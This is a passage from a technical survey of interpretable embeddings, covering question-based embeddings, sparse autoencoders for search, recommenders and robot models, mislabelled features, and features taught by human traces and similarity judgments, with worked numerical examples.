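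Such errors can do little harm to a task score and still mislead a reader. Benara and colleagues trained a single small model to answer all 674 of their questions, and it matched the language model's answers 88.5% of the time. The average correlation with brain activity barely changed, from 0.114 to 0.111, because each prediction combined many answers and the errors partly cancelled out. A person who looks at one wrong answer gets no such benefit. (Using probabilities instead of yes or no raised the correlation to 0.113, though decimals also leave more room for leakage.)

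Another weakness of the classifiers of Sun and colleagues and of Oda and colleagues is that they receive AnglE's vector instead of the text, so they can't recover any detail the vector omits. If AnglE misplaces a text, many answers about it may be wrong at once. A reader who finds a wrong answer can't tell whether AnglE or the classifier caused it, so readable questions only partly solve the problem of debugging embeddings.

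A classifier may also learn to predict something other than the answer to its question. In the hierarchy, each classifier trains on 100 texts, half of them from the group that produced the question. If nearly all the texts about blood pressure in that sample have the answer yes, a classifier can do well by detecting blood pressure, whatever the question was. The texts from neighbouring groups make this shortcut less reliable but don't rule it out.

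### Overlapping questions

Two questions can measure nearly the same thing. Of the 29 questions that Benara and colleagues selected, one was about whether the sentence *mentions* a specific location or place and another was about whether it *references* one. The two questions had almost identical average weights. A reader who looked at only one would underestimate how much places matter to the prediction.

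Overlap also distorts similarity. Suppose the designer adds "Is something broken?" to the four questions about the ovens. The answer is yes for both texts, so the embeddings become (1,1,1,0,1) and (1,1,0,1,1), and their similarity rises from 0.67 to 0.75. The new question adds almost no information, but faults now count twice.

Sun and colleagues remove a question if the cosine similarity between its embedding and another question's is above 0.8. This catches many paraphrases, but two questions can be worded differently and still get the same answer for nearly every text. Sun and colleagues also found that the language model tended to join two conditions to make a question more selective, so they told it to avoid "and" and "or" where possible. For example, a reader who sees a yes to the hierarchy's question about a "clinical or educational context" can't tell which of the two applies.

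### What a user could correct

A user could correct an answer, a weight or a question. If the classifier for businesses wrongly answers yes for Text B, perhaps because it mentions buying an oven, the similarity rises to 0.87. Changing the answer to no returns it to 0.67. With thousands of questions, one correction has much less effect. If two texts share 449 yes answers, removing one reduces the numerator of the similarity by only about 0.2%. Correcting an answer also affects only one input, as in a concept bottleneck.

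Benara and colleagues learned one weight per question for their search test. A user could in principle set these weights by hand, and each change would affect every text. For example, somebody who wants to find faults of any kind could set the weight of the question about kitchen appliances to zero, which reduces the similarity of the two texts to 0.5. This is less dependable when questions overlap, because a second question about appliances would keep its weight.

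Deleting a question is equally simple. Adding or rewording one takes more work because the software needs a new answer for every text. If trained classifiers answer the questions, it also needs a new classifier and answers to train it on. Benara and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the relevant questions from a list of 100 for each of four sets of texts. It kept about 26 on average, and the gap between texts of different categories and those of the same category doubled, from 0.095 to 0.191. A person could make the same selection from 100 questions, but hardly from 9,614.

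None of the four papers that introduced QA-Emb, CQG-MBQA, LDIR and the hierarchy reports an experiment in which users read an embedding to find or correct a fault. Wang and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. Oda and colleagues inspected only a sample of their questions because there were too many to read, and they call for a fuller evaluation with people. Their count of questions measures the explanation's length, but not whether a reader would notice a wrong answer.

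## Finding readable directions in a finished embedding

Many embeddings are already in use, and retraining them around a list of named concepts may cost too much. Even if no single dimension is readable, some directions in the embedding may be. An engineer can look for these directions without changing the original network. If she knows which feature she wants, she can build a direction from examples of it. Otherwise, she can train a second network to find thousands of candidate directions and then work out what each one means.

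### Directions from contrasting words

A word embedding gives every word a vector. To find a direction for size, an engineer picks seed words for each end of the scale, such as "large" and "small", and subtracts the vectors at one end from those at the other. The size score of any other word $w$ is the length of its vector along the resulting direction $d$:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{w \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

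Suppose "large" is at (3, 2) and "small" is at (1, 1), so $d = (2, 1)$. If "kettle" is at (2, 1) and "teaspoon" is at (1, 4), the kettle scores 2.24 and the teaspoon 2.68. The teaspoon scores higher on size because the two seed words also differ in dimension 2, which is unrelated to size in this example.

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, correct such errors by combining the seed words with people's ratings of where other words fall on the scale. If people rate the teaspoon 1 and the kettle 2, the only vector whose dot products with the two words' vectors match these ratings is (1, 0), which ignores dimension 2. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a few ratings would fit many directions, and the seed words help to choose among them. They tested the method on properties of objects, such as size and danger,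 and on how formal or complex a text is. The method predicted ratings much better than seed words alone, especially where the seed words had done badly.

This is a cheap way to make one feature readable, but someone has to think of the feature first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of features. It rewrites an embedding $x$ as a much longer vector $h$ in which only a few entries are active, then tries to rebuild $x$ from those entries:

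$$h = \text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d.$$

The encoder first computes a weighted sum of the embedding's values for each entry, replaces negative results with zero, and keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder then multiplies each active entry's value by the matching column of $W_d$, which is a direction in the original embedding space, and adds the results to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights of both to reduce the reconstruction loss $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ over many embeddings.

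An older version penalises the sum of the entries instead of setting a limit $k$. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that this penalty can make the values systematically too low. In either version, some entries may never become active, so designers often add a second loss that trains these dead entries to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

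As a small example, the robot's two-dimensional embedding represents a close laptop by the arrow (1, 0), a tilting mug by (−0.5, 0.866) and a nearby hand by (−0.5, −0.866). Suppose we train an autoencoder with three entries and $k = 1$, and the rows of $W_e$ and the columns of $W_d$ both become these arrows, with all biases at zero.

If only a hand is nearby, the embedding is (−0.5, −0.866). The encoder's weighted sums are −0.5, −0.5 and 1, so $h$ is (0, 0, 1). The decoder multiplies the third arrow by 1 and recovers the embedding exactly. Unlike the embedding's two numbers, the three entries of $h$ are readable because each stands for one event.

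The engineer still has to find out which event each entry stands for. She collects the scenes where the third entry is highest, sees a hand in all of them and labels the entry "hand nearby". When there are thousands of entries, a language model usually labels them.

To steer the robot, she changes an entry and passes the result to the rest of the network. If the "hand" is only an empty glove, she can set the third entry to 0. The decoder then outputs (0, 0), and the robot behaves as if nothing were in the way.

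The autoencoder can also miss things. If the laptop is present at strength 0.8 and the tilt at 0.4, the embedding is (0.6, 0.346). The weighted sums are 0.6, 0 and −0.6, so the display shows a laptop at 0.6 and no tilt. The reconstruction is (0.6, 0), with a loss of 0.12. Passing this reconstruction to the rest of the network would alter the robot's behaviour even if the engineer changed nothing. She can avoid this by adding only her change to the original embedding. For instance, raising the laptop entry by 0.4 would give (1.0, 0.346), which keeps the part the autoencoder missed.

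### Steering a search

O'Neill and colleagues applied this method to the embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Their autoencoders had between 3,072 and 9,216 entries, of which 16 to 64 were active for each abstract. GPT-4o labelled each entry from the five abstracts that activated it most and some that didn't activate it, and GPT-4o-mini tested the labels on other abstracts. The median correlation between its predictions and the truth was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics, but only 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science.

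The steering test used 50 search queries in each field. Steering switched off one active entry in each query's embedding and raised an inactive one. A language model acting as judge compared the search results before and after, and had to pick the changed entries from five options. For comparison, another language model reworded the query to have the same effect. When both methods kept the query at a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the judge identified the changes about 20% more accurately with steering than with rewording.

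This shows that the entries affect the search as their labels suggest, at least for the well-labelled entries that O'Neill and colleagues selected. But the software chose the changes at random, so nobody knows whether they would have helped a researcher find a paper.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, did the same for sentences. They expanded the 1,024 dimensions of E5, a sentence embedding model, into 12,288 entries. With 32 active entries per sentence, the autoencoder reproduced 93% of the embeddings' variance. In one example, they searched Wikipedia for sentences similar to one about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery. When they set the entry for industrial safety to zero, the top result fell to ninth place and sentences about changes to regulations rose. This result is promising, but one query is little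 evidence of how often such a change works or what else it disturbs.

Reproducing most of the variance also doesn't guarantee good search results. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) measured the loss by training autoencoders on the embeddings of 8.8 million passages and scoring each search by the rank of the first relevant passage in the top ten. The original embeddings scored 0.411. Park, Kim and Ko also gave a language model the intrusion test, with one intruder among ten passages.

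| Active entries per text | Search score | Share of original score | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.328 | 80% | 86% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 84% | 81% |
| 128 | 0.371 | 90% | 76% |

More active entries made the search more accurate and the individual entries harder to recognise. A designer therefore has to choose between the two.

Park and colleagues also built a search engine that matches texts by their active entries, much as older search engines match words. It scored 0.368, compared with 0.183 for BM25. BM25 had beaten the question-based embeddings on other search tests, so directions found in an embedding may preserve more of the information useful for search than a list of questions does.

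Two of Park and colleagues' tests used human annotators. In the first, annotators saw the labels and strengths of a passage's active entries and tried to pick that passage out of ten. They were right 94% of the time, but the other nine passages were random, so knowing the subject was probably enough. In the second, annotators saw a query, two passages and the labels for all three, and predicted which passage the model had ranked higher. They were right 90% to 94% of the time, but they could often have guessed the answer by reading the passages, and the main results don't include a score for annotators who worked without the labels.

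### Reading a collection of texts

Analysts can also use the entries to find out what a collection contains. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass each document through Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with an existing sparse autoencoder of 65,536 entries. They run the autoencoder on the model's internal vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and keep each entry's highest value across the document. The language model only reads the documents, so they can come from any source.

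To compare two collections, the software counts how many documents in each one activate an entry, and lists the entries with the largest differences. When Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other language models, this method suggested that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often. A language model then checked the answers and found a difference of 20 percentage points. Using language models to compare the answers directly cost two to eight times as much and revealed smaller differences on average.

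The method can also find pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts, some of them in Croatian and full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The sparse autoencoder recovered the planted connections, while a language model that read the texts found them only when the texts were in certain orders. In the training data of the language model Tulu-3, the researchers found that maths prompts in a particular format occurred with the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the answers, and the model had learned this pattern.

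The autoencoder has 65,536 entries, so it is more likely than a designer's list of concepts to include the relevant feature. But it produces a long list of pairs, and an analyst still has to decide which ones matter. Jiang and colleagues also wrote new labels for the top 200 entries in their comparisons of language models, because some of the existing labels were bad.

### Control panels for recommendations

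A recommender system based on collaborative filtering learns only from records of who chose what. It may turn the list of films a person liked into an embedding, then use it to compute a score for every other film. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) insert a sparse autoencoder between these two steps. The autoencoder represents the person's taste as a short list of active entries, which the software can present as a control panel.

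The recommender never receives a description of any film, so Spišák and colleagues take the labels from tags that people have attached to films, such as "love story" or "David Lynch". They run each film through the network on its own and look for entries that respond to films with a particular tag.

To steer the recommendations, the software scales a user's entries $z$ so that they add up to 1, giving $\bar{z}$, and then mixes in the chosen entry $j$:

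$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{z} + \alpha\, e_j.$$

Here $e_j$ is a vector with 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. For example, a user might have 0.6 on musicals and 0.4 on film noir. Adding love stories with $\alpha = 0.15$ gives 0.51 on musicals, 0.34 on film noir and 0.15 on love stories, so the user's original tastes still make up 85% of the total. In a real example with the same $\alpha$, boosting love stories for someone who liked classic Hollywood films and musicals brought up *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*.

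Inserting the autoencoder slightly reduces accuracy even if nobody adjusts the controls. Accuracy is measured by a score that is higher when films the user liked appear near the top of the list. With eight active entries, ELSA, one of the two recommenders, kept 87% of its original score. With 32 it kept 94%, and a loss function better suited to ELSA raised this to 97%.

The other recommender, MultVAE, was much harder to steer. Spišák and colleagues tried two ways of choosing an entry for a tag, picking either the entry that best represents the tag or the one whose response is most specific to it. The first method worked better for ELSA but failed completely for MultVAE, because it matched many tags to the same entries. The second worked to some extent for MultVAE. A control panel can therefore look equally sensible for both systems even though many of its controls do nothing useful in one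 of them.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, built what they call an "equalizer" for a recommender that predicts the next film from the order of earlier ones. For each genre, they looked for the sparse autoencoder entry that correlated best with it. These correlations averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best dimensions of the original embedding. The correlation was 0.71 for horror but only 0.29 for crime. Broad categories were generally difficult. On a music dataset, an original dimension matched pop music much better than any entry did.

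For one user, setting the science fiction entry to 2 added several science fiction films to the list, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them. For another, setting it to 0 removed only some of the science fiction films, probably because other entries also carried information about the genre. Setting it to −2 removed them all, though the encoder never produces negative values. Across users, values between −2 and 2 usually reduced recommendation accuracy by less than 10%. Klenitskiy and colleagues advise caution above 5, where accuracy can fall sharply.

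Entries can also help detect and reduce a recommender's bias towards popular items. In *From Insight to Intervention*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) invented users who liked only the most popular tenth of items and others who liked only the least popular tenth. These two groups mark the ends of a scale, as seed words do. To find the entries that respond to popularity, the software takes the difference between the groups' average values for each entry and divides it by the entry's typical spread. It then lowers the entries that favour popular items and raises those that favour unpopular ones. Ahmadov and Mansoury report that this gave unpopular items fairer exposure with little loss of accuracy.

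All three studies measured their results on recorded choices. Spišák and colleagues cite earlier research in which people benefited from some control over a recommender, but those people used other controls, such as a setting for how danceable the music should be. It remains unclear whether users would understand the new labels, or like the films they got after moving a slider.

### Robot models and features with several dimensions

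A genre is roughly present or absent, but many features a robot relies on, such as the position of its gripper, vary continuously. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to such features. As a continuous feature changes, the embedding may move along a curve. Each entry in an ordinary sparse autoencoder has one fixed direction, so it takes several entries to cover the curve in pieces. The coffee robot might then have separate entries for a laptop that is very close, at medium distance and far away. To correct the encoded distance, its owner would have to turn one entry down and another up.

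The proposed alternative groups the entries into blocks, for example of three, that become active or inactive together. The overall magnitude of a block's values shows how strongly its feature is present, and the three values together give a position within that feature, such as where the gripper is.

In one test, the robot model had to reach for one of two objects at opposite ends of a table. The researchers looked for the smallest set of changes inside the network that would send the arm to the other object, without changing the camera image or the instruction. They tried this at three places in the network, then applied the same changes to new scenes. Each percentage is the effect of these changes as a share of the effect of copying over the network's full internal values.

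| What the vectors represent | Single entries changed | Effect | Blocks changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name of the object | 3.5 | 82% | 2.2 | 84% |
| The camera image | 36.3 | 97% | 20.4 | 85% |
| The position of the target | 1.0 | 98% | 1.0 | 100% |

The blocks needed fewer changes than single entries in two of the three places, but each block contains three numbers. For the camera image, changing about 61 numbers in blocks had less effect than changing about 36 single entries. On this test, at least, the blocks' advantage is that they keep related numbers together, which might make them easier to understand.

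Rotating a block's three axes, like rotating the axes for distance and tilt, doesn't change the reconstruction if the encoder and decoder are adjusted to match. A person can therefore read a block's three numbers together as a position on a chart, but can't assume that each number means something on its own.

The same study traced a behaviour back to the training data, using a block that responded when the robot recovered from a failed attempt. The data most responsible for this behaviour made up less than 1.4% of the training tokens, and excluding that data from training was enough to remove the behaviour. A developer could use this method to find the data behind an unwanted behaviour, but a robot's owner could not, because she has neither the data nor the means to retrain the robot.

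Sparse entries can also help predict that a robot is about to fail. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 simulated attempts at household tasks by the robot model OpenVLA, about half of which succeeded. They restarted each failing attempt from saved points to estimate when it could no longer succeed. Before that moment, a classifier using sparse entries scored 0.71 at telling failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using the original embedding scored 0.65, but the margins of error overlap widely.

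The warnings would be hard to rely on. At a sensitive setting, the sparse classifier gave a timely alarm for 88% of the failures but also a false alarm for 64% of the successes. At a stricter setting, false alarms fell to 14% of the successes, but timely alarms fell to 33% of the failures. The advantage of the sparse entries is that a developer can see what activates them. One entry was highest when the robot stood almost still beside the object it was supposed to pick up, and 29 of the 30 attempts that activated it most strongly failed. The entry describes the failure well but doesn't show what made the robot stop.

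### Different runs, different directions

A control panel would be more trustworthy if it showed the features that the network really uses. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained an autoencoder with 131,000 entries on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, and runs with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Autoencoders with the top-k rule depended more on the seed than the older version with a penalty.

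A user who had learned the meanings of 100 typical entries might find only about 30 of them again after retraining the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the entries are a useful way to divide up an embedding but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. An engineer can avoid relearning the entries by keeping the same autoencoder and labels, but only until someone updates the underlying network.

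The entries also depend on how many the designer asks for. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether there is one correct set of basic features. Larger autoencoders learned features that smaller ones had missed, so the smaller sets were incomplete. But many entries in the larger ones were combinations, such as an entry for Einstein that broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". O'Neill and colleagues also found that larger autoencoders divided topics into narrower ones. The film recommender of Klenitskiy and colleagues had one entry for the *Star Wars* series and separate entries for individual films in it.

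Defenders can reply that a set of entries doesn't have to be the only correct one to be useful. A film editor may want a control for a whole series, while a fan may want one for a single film. O'Neill and colleagues partly address this by grouping entries into families, in which a general entry is often active alongside more specific ones. Steering a whole family worked about as well as steering one entry, but it beat rewriting the query only when the aim was to reduce a topic. The lack of a single correct set is a bigger problem for debugging. If a fault involves several entries, someone who corrects only one may wrongly believe the fault is gone.

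### Wrong labels

An entry with a clear meaning can still have the wrong label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an entry that separated places in Italy from other places almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989 where 0.5 is chance. It had been automatically labeled as responding to names of researchers and scientific authors. A user searching the labels for Italy would have missed it, and switching it off to hide researchers' names would have affected text about Italy.

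A label can also fit most examples but leave out a condition. Another entry, labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at identifying English sentences containing that phrase. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the entry did not respond to the French phrase. An English speaker who checked the label against a hundred examples might not have noticed this limitation.

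Some entries have no accurate short label. Shin and Kim found an entry that responded to "Ajax", whether the word meant the football club, the warship or the Greek hero. Setting that entry to zero to remove football results would also affect searches about ships and myths.

Testing labels on new examples catches some of these errors. Rogers and colleagues used new video clips to test automatic descriptions for 12 combinations of an entry and a robot task. The average score was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. But one description, about an open gripper approaching a pot it had not yet grasped, scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. A control panel ought to show a score beside each label, because users couldn't spot a failure like this from the average.

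Some newer methods describe a whole vector in words instead of labeling its entries. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a language model to take another model's internal vectors as input and answer questions about them. Such a model can answer a question that no single entry covers, and its answers are easier to read than a list of 32 labels. But the answers contain no values that a user can overwrite, and they don't show which part of the vector they came from. The language model can also produce a plausible answer that the vector doesn't support. With a sparse autoencoder, a user can at least check an entry's label by comparing it with the entry's value across inputs.

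### Comparison with simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether sparse entries help in practice, using 113 classification tasks such as recognising newspaper headlines that had made the front page. They trained classifiers on the internal vectors of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Some used up to 128 of the most relevant sparse entries, while others used the original vectors with standard methods, the simplest of which was logistic regression, a classifier based on a weighted sum.

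They imagined an engineer who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. When her options included the sparse classifiers, she chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, but her average result was slightly worse than without them. This conclusion held when there were few examples or the classes were very unequal in size. In separate comparisons, the sparse classifiers did not beat logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse than it when the new data differed from the training data.

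An earlier study by Bricken and others found a small advantage for classifiers that used sparse entries, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifiers it compared them with may have been too weak. In their own tests, the sparse classifiers won on 19.6% of tasks when they could use every token of a text and the ordinary ones could use only the last token. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers also had a good way to use every token.

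The recommender study by Klenitskiy and colleagues had a similar result for steering. For science fiction, action and fantasy, a direction learned by logistic regression from genre labels changed the recommendations about as much as a sparse entry from the autoencoder did. The logistic regression direction worked better for children's films and worse for westerns. The researchers consider this a success for the autoencoder because it learned without labels. But an engineer who already has genre labels could get similar control with much less work.

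The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. One of the 113 tasks was to distinguish text by people from text by ChatGPT. A single entry did this with a score of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to check the data, where they found a spurious correlation they hadn't suspected. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

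Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that they could have found it without the autoencoder. They ran the logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it responded most to punctuation. They concede that the sparse entries save work, because labels for many of them are already available online, and that an autoencoder can separate several causes that a single classifier would combine into one direction. They also note that success at classification only indirectly measures whether a method helps people understand a model.

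## Learning dimensions from what users show and compare

After a sparse autoencoder is trained, someone has to work out what each dimension means. Users can instead supply the meaning during training, for example by moving a robot's arm to show a single feature, comparing whole paths, or accepting and rejecting parts of a written definition. Only some of these methods produce dimensions that users can read.

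### Showing one feature at a time

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues teach a feature with a feature trace, in which the owner guides the arm from where the feature is strongest to where it is weakest, such as outwards from above the laptop. The software records a series of states along the way and assumes that the feature never increases from one state to the next. They chose this over labelling positions with numbers, such as 0.8 for a mug near the laptop and 0.3 for one further away, because a network would need very many labels and people are unreliable at putting numbers on what they want.

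It then trains a small network $\phi$ that turns a state into one number. For a state $s$ that comes before $s'$ in a trace, the outputs give a probability that $s$ has the higher value, and the loss adds up the errors over all such pairs:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}, \qquad L_{\text{ord}} = -\sum_{(s,s')} \log P(s \succ s').$$

If the outputs are 2 for the earlier state and 1 for the later one, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the outputs are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31.

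A trace of ten states contains $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ ordered pairs. The traces in the study averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length contains 465 pairs. These totals overstate how much the owner has told the robot, since in the ten-state trace the nine comparisons between neighbouring states imply the other 36. The pairs also cover only places the arm passed through, so the owner should start traces at several heights and move off in several directions.

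If the loss only enforced the order within each trace, one trace could run from 5 down to 3 and another from 2 down to 0, although both started above the laptop. A second term in the loss therefore pulls the starting values of all traces together, and does the same for the final values. If a trace has to start where the feature is at half its maximum strength, the owner can enter a percentage.

Each network has a single output, so training can't mix distance with tilt by rotating the axes. The owner also knows what the number should mean before training begins, and she can check it by moving the arm and watching the value. But the traces show only which of two states is closer to the laptop, not by how much, so a value of 0.5 need not mean half the distance.

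The number can also depend on the wrong input. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train on the arm's positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data. They gave each network only one kind of input, so somebody had to know in advance that distance depends on position and tilt depends on orientation. A household user would need the designer to make that choice.

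### Traces from experts and novices

An expert taught six features on a real robot arm, and the researchers compared the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 states across the arm's reach. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and distance from the laptop. A feature whose value was high above either of two objects, and somewhat high between them, took more traces and was learned only roughly.

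Twelve novices then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features were far more accurate than an untrained network. They were also not significantly worse than features from expert traces in the same simulator, but twelve people are too few to establish that the two were equally good. Several participants knew which movement they wanted to show but found dragging a simulated arm with a mouse frustrating. All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers had told them which features to teach.

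An owner at home may not know that a feature is missing until the robot misbehaves. In one version of the method, the software compares the push she gives to correct the robot with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the only known features are height and tilt, a hard sideways push away from the laptop changes neither of them much, so it seems harder than necessary. The software treats this as a sign that a feature is missing and asks her for traces. After learning the feature, it uses the original push to set the new weight. A clumsy push can also seem harder than necessary, and Bobu, Peng and colleagues note that telling a missing feature from human error remains difficult, particularly with inexperienced users.

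When only one feature was missing, the novices' traces led to a more accurate reward than a large network trained on expert demonstrations did, but the novices' features gave no reliable advantage when the robot had to learn every feature from traces. The novices were at a disadvantage because they worked in the simulator, while the demonstrations came from an expert using the real arm. But an expert also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights on the novices' features, so neither result shows what a novice could do alone.

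### Asking which paths are alike

Feature traces require a person to separate what she cares about into features and show them one by one. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses an easier task, in which she watches three paths and picks the two that are most alike.

They ask about similarity before preference because opposite preferences can depend on the same features. The owner may want a full mug kept away from the laptop, but an espresso close to it so that the rest of the table stays clear. Both preferences depend on the distance to the laptop, so an embedding that captures this distance could help the robot learn either one.

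The network turns each path $\xi$ into a vector $\phi(\xi)$, and the distance between two paths is $d(\xi_1,\xi_2) = \lVert\phi(\xi_1)-\phi(\xi_2)\rVert^2$. If the owner says that $P_1$ and $P_2$ are alike and $N$ is the odd one out, the loss for her answer is

$$\max\bigl(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_1,N) + \alpha,\, 0\bigr) + \max\bigl(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_2,N) + \alpha,\, 0\bigr).$$

The loss is zero when the distance between the two similar paths is at least the margin $\alpha$ smaller than the distance from either of them to the odd one.

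Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, distance from the laptop and tilt, and places three paths at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). The squared distances are 1 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 5 between B and C. With a margin of 1, the loss is zero if the owner pairs A with B. If she pairs A with C, the loss is 4, and training will move A and C closer together or B farther away.

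Turning the axes by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example with $z_1$ and $z_2$, changes the paths' coordinates to (0, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, −1.41). The squared distances are still 1, 4 and 5, so every possible answer has the same loss as before. An embedding can therefore match all of the owner's judgments and still have axes that each mix distance with tilt.

The experiments could not have revealed this problem, because they measured how well a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions recovered each true feature. In simulations with four features, software answered between 100 and 1,000 questions by comparing the true feature values. On a simulated robot arm, 100 answers were too few to be useful, but with 1,000 the embedding predicted the features better than embeddings trained to reconstruct paths or trained on preferences between paths. An untrained network also often beat the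 preference-trained embeddings, and Bobu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a representation with the wrong bias is worse than none.

Ten people then answered 100 questions each about two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The shared embedding predicted these features about twice as well as an untrained network. It also improved predictions of individual preferences, though by much less than in simulation. An embedding trained on nine people's answers worked almost as well for the tenth, so a household might be able to use one trained by other people.

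Predictions were slightly better for the six participants whose assigned preferences involved both features. The researchers take this as a hint that the embedding had entangled the two. We would expect this from the rotation argument, since nothing in the loss penalizes entanglement.

### How many answers are needed

A rough count is possible if the embedding is a linear map $\phi(x) = Wx$, where $x$ holds the $p$ raw numbers that describe a path. The squared distance between two paths is then

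$$(x-x')^{T} M\, (x-x'), \qquad M = W^{T}W.$$

The owner's answers can reveal $M$, but nothing else about $W$, so the rotation of the axes stays unknown however many questions she answers.

Because $M$ is symmetric, it has $p(p+1)/2$ independent entries. Multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no answer, so there is one fewer number to find. That leaves nine for four raw numbers, and more than two million for the simulated arm's paths, which had 2,037 raw numbers. If the embedding has only $d$ dimensions, there are $dp - d(d-1)/2 - 1$ numbers to find, or 8,141 for the arm with $d = 4$.

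Each answer picks one of three options, so it carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Narrowing one number to a tenth of its range takes about 3.32 bits. Learning the nine numbers to that precision therefore takes at least 19 answers, and learning the 8,141 numbers takes about 17,000, even if every question is ideal and every answer is correct.

*SIRL* got useful results from 1,000 answers partly because the simulated paths were smooth. Neighbouring points on a smooth path are nearly the same, so most of the 2,037 numbers describing each path are redundant. An approximate embedding can also be good enough to predict preferences. The calculation is only a guide because *SIRL*'s network was not linear, but it shows why the choice of input matters. An engineer who can describe a path with twenty relevant numbers instead of two thousand saves the owner a great deal of work.

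### How well taught representations align

Bobu, Peng and colleagues collected the few studies that had measured how closely a robot's representation matches a person's. The comparison in each case is with raw observations:

| What people supplied | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert feature traces on a real arm | Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues | About a third of the error |
| Noisy feature traces | Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues | About the same error |
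| Task data, combined with proxy tasks | Tucker and others | Up to 60% better alignment |
| Enough similarity answers | Bobu, Liu and colleagues | Better in most cases |
| Too few similarity answers | Bobu, Liu and colleagues | Poor alignment |

The numbers are not comparable between rows. The figure of a third of the error refers to errors in a learned reward, while the 60% improvement refers to distances between representations and is a best case. The "raw observations" baselines also differ. For the feature traces, the baseline was a large network trained on demonstrations. For *SIRL*, it was presumably the untrained network, since none of the four baselines the paper lists uses raw observations directly.

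Still, across the studies, people's input about the representation helped when it was accurate and there was enough of it. Without such input, an embedding trained to reconstruct paths did reasonably well in a small grid world, but on the simulated arm it did no better than the raw observations and sometimes slightly worse.

As with the alignment formula, a low error in these studies doesn't mean that any single dimension is readable.

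### Teaching a definition by yes and no

Sometimes the raw inputs already have names, but there are too many of them. A hospital record may contain any of a thousand codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, while a psychiatrist thinks in terms of a few conditions such as anxiety. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) defines each condition by a list of codes. "Anxiety" is 1 if the record contains at least one code on its list, and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of these values gives the prediction.

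The user and the software build each list together:

1. The user starts the list with one code, such as "generalized anxiety".
2. The software works out how accurate the predictions would be with each untried code added, and keeps the best 5%.
3. From these, it proposes the code that the user seems most likely to accept, because it tends to appear in the same records as codes she has already accepted.
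4. She accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, the software adds the code and adjusts the weights.

Step 3 is needed because a code can improve the predictions without belonging to the condition. "Other insomnia" might help predict a patient's treatment, but adding it to the list for anxiety would make the name "anxiety" misleading.

The researchers tested this on two tasks. One was to predict from the words in its reviews whether a restaurant had a good or bad rating. The other was to predict whether a patient with depression would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of a first antidepressant. They wrote the correct lists themselves, with advice from a psychiatrist for the patients, and simulated a user who accepted exactly the codes or words on those lists. After ten proposals per concept, the accuracies were as follows, with 50% as chance for the predictions:

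| Method | Restaurants: concepts | Restaurants: prediction | Patients: concepts | Patients: prediction |
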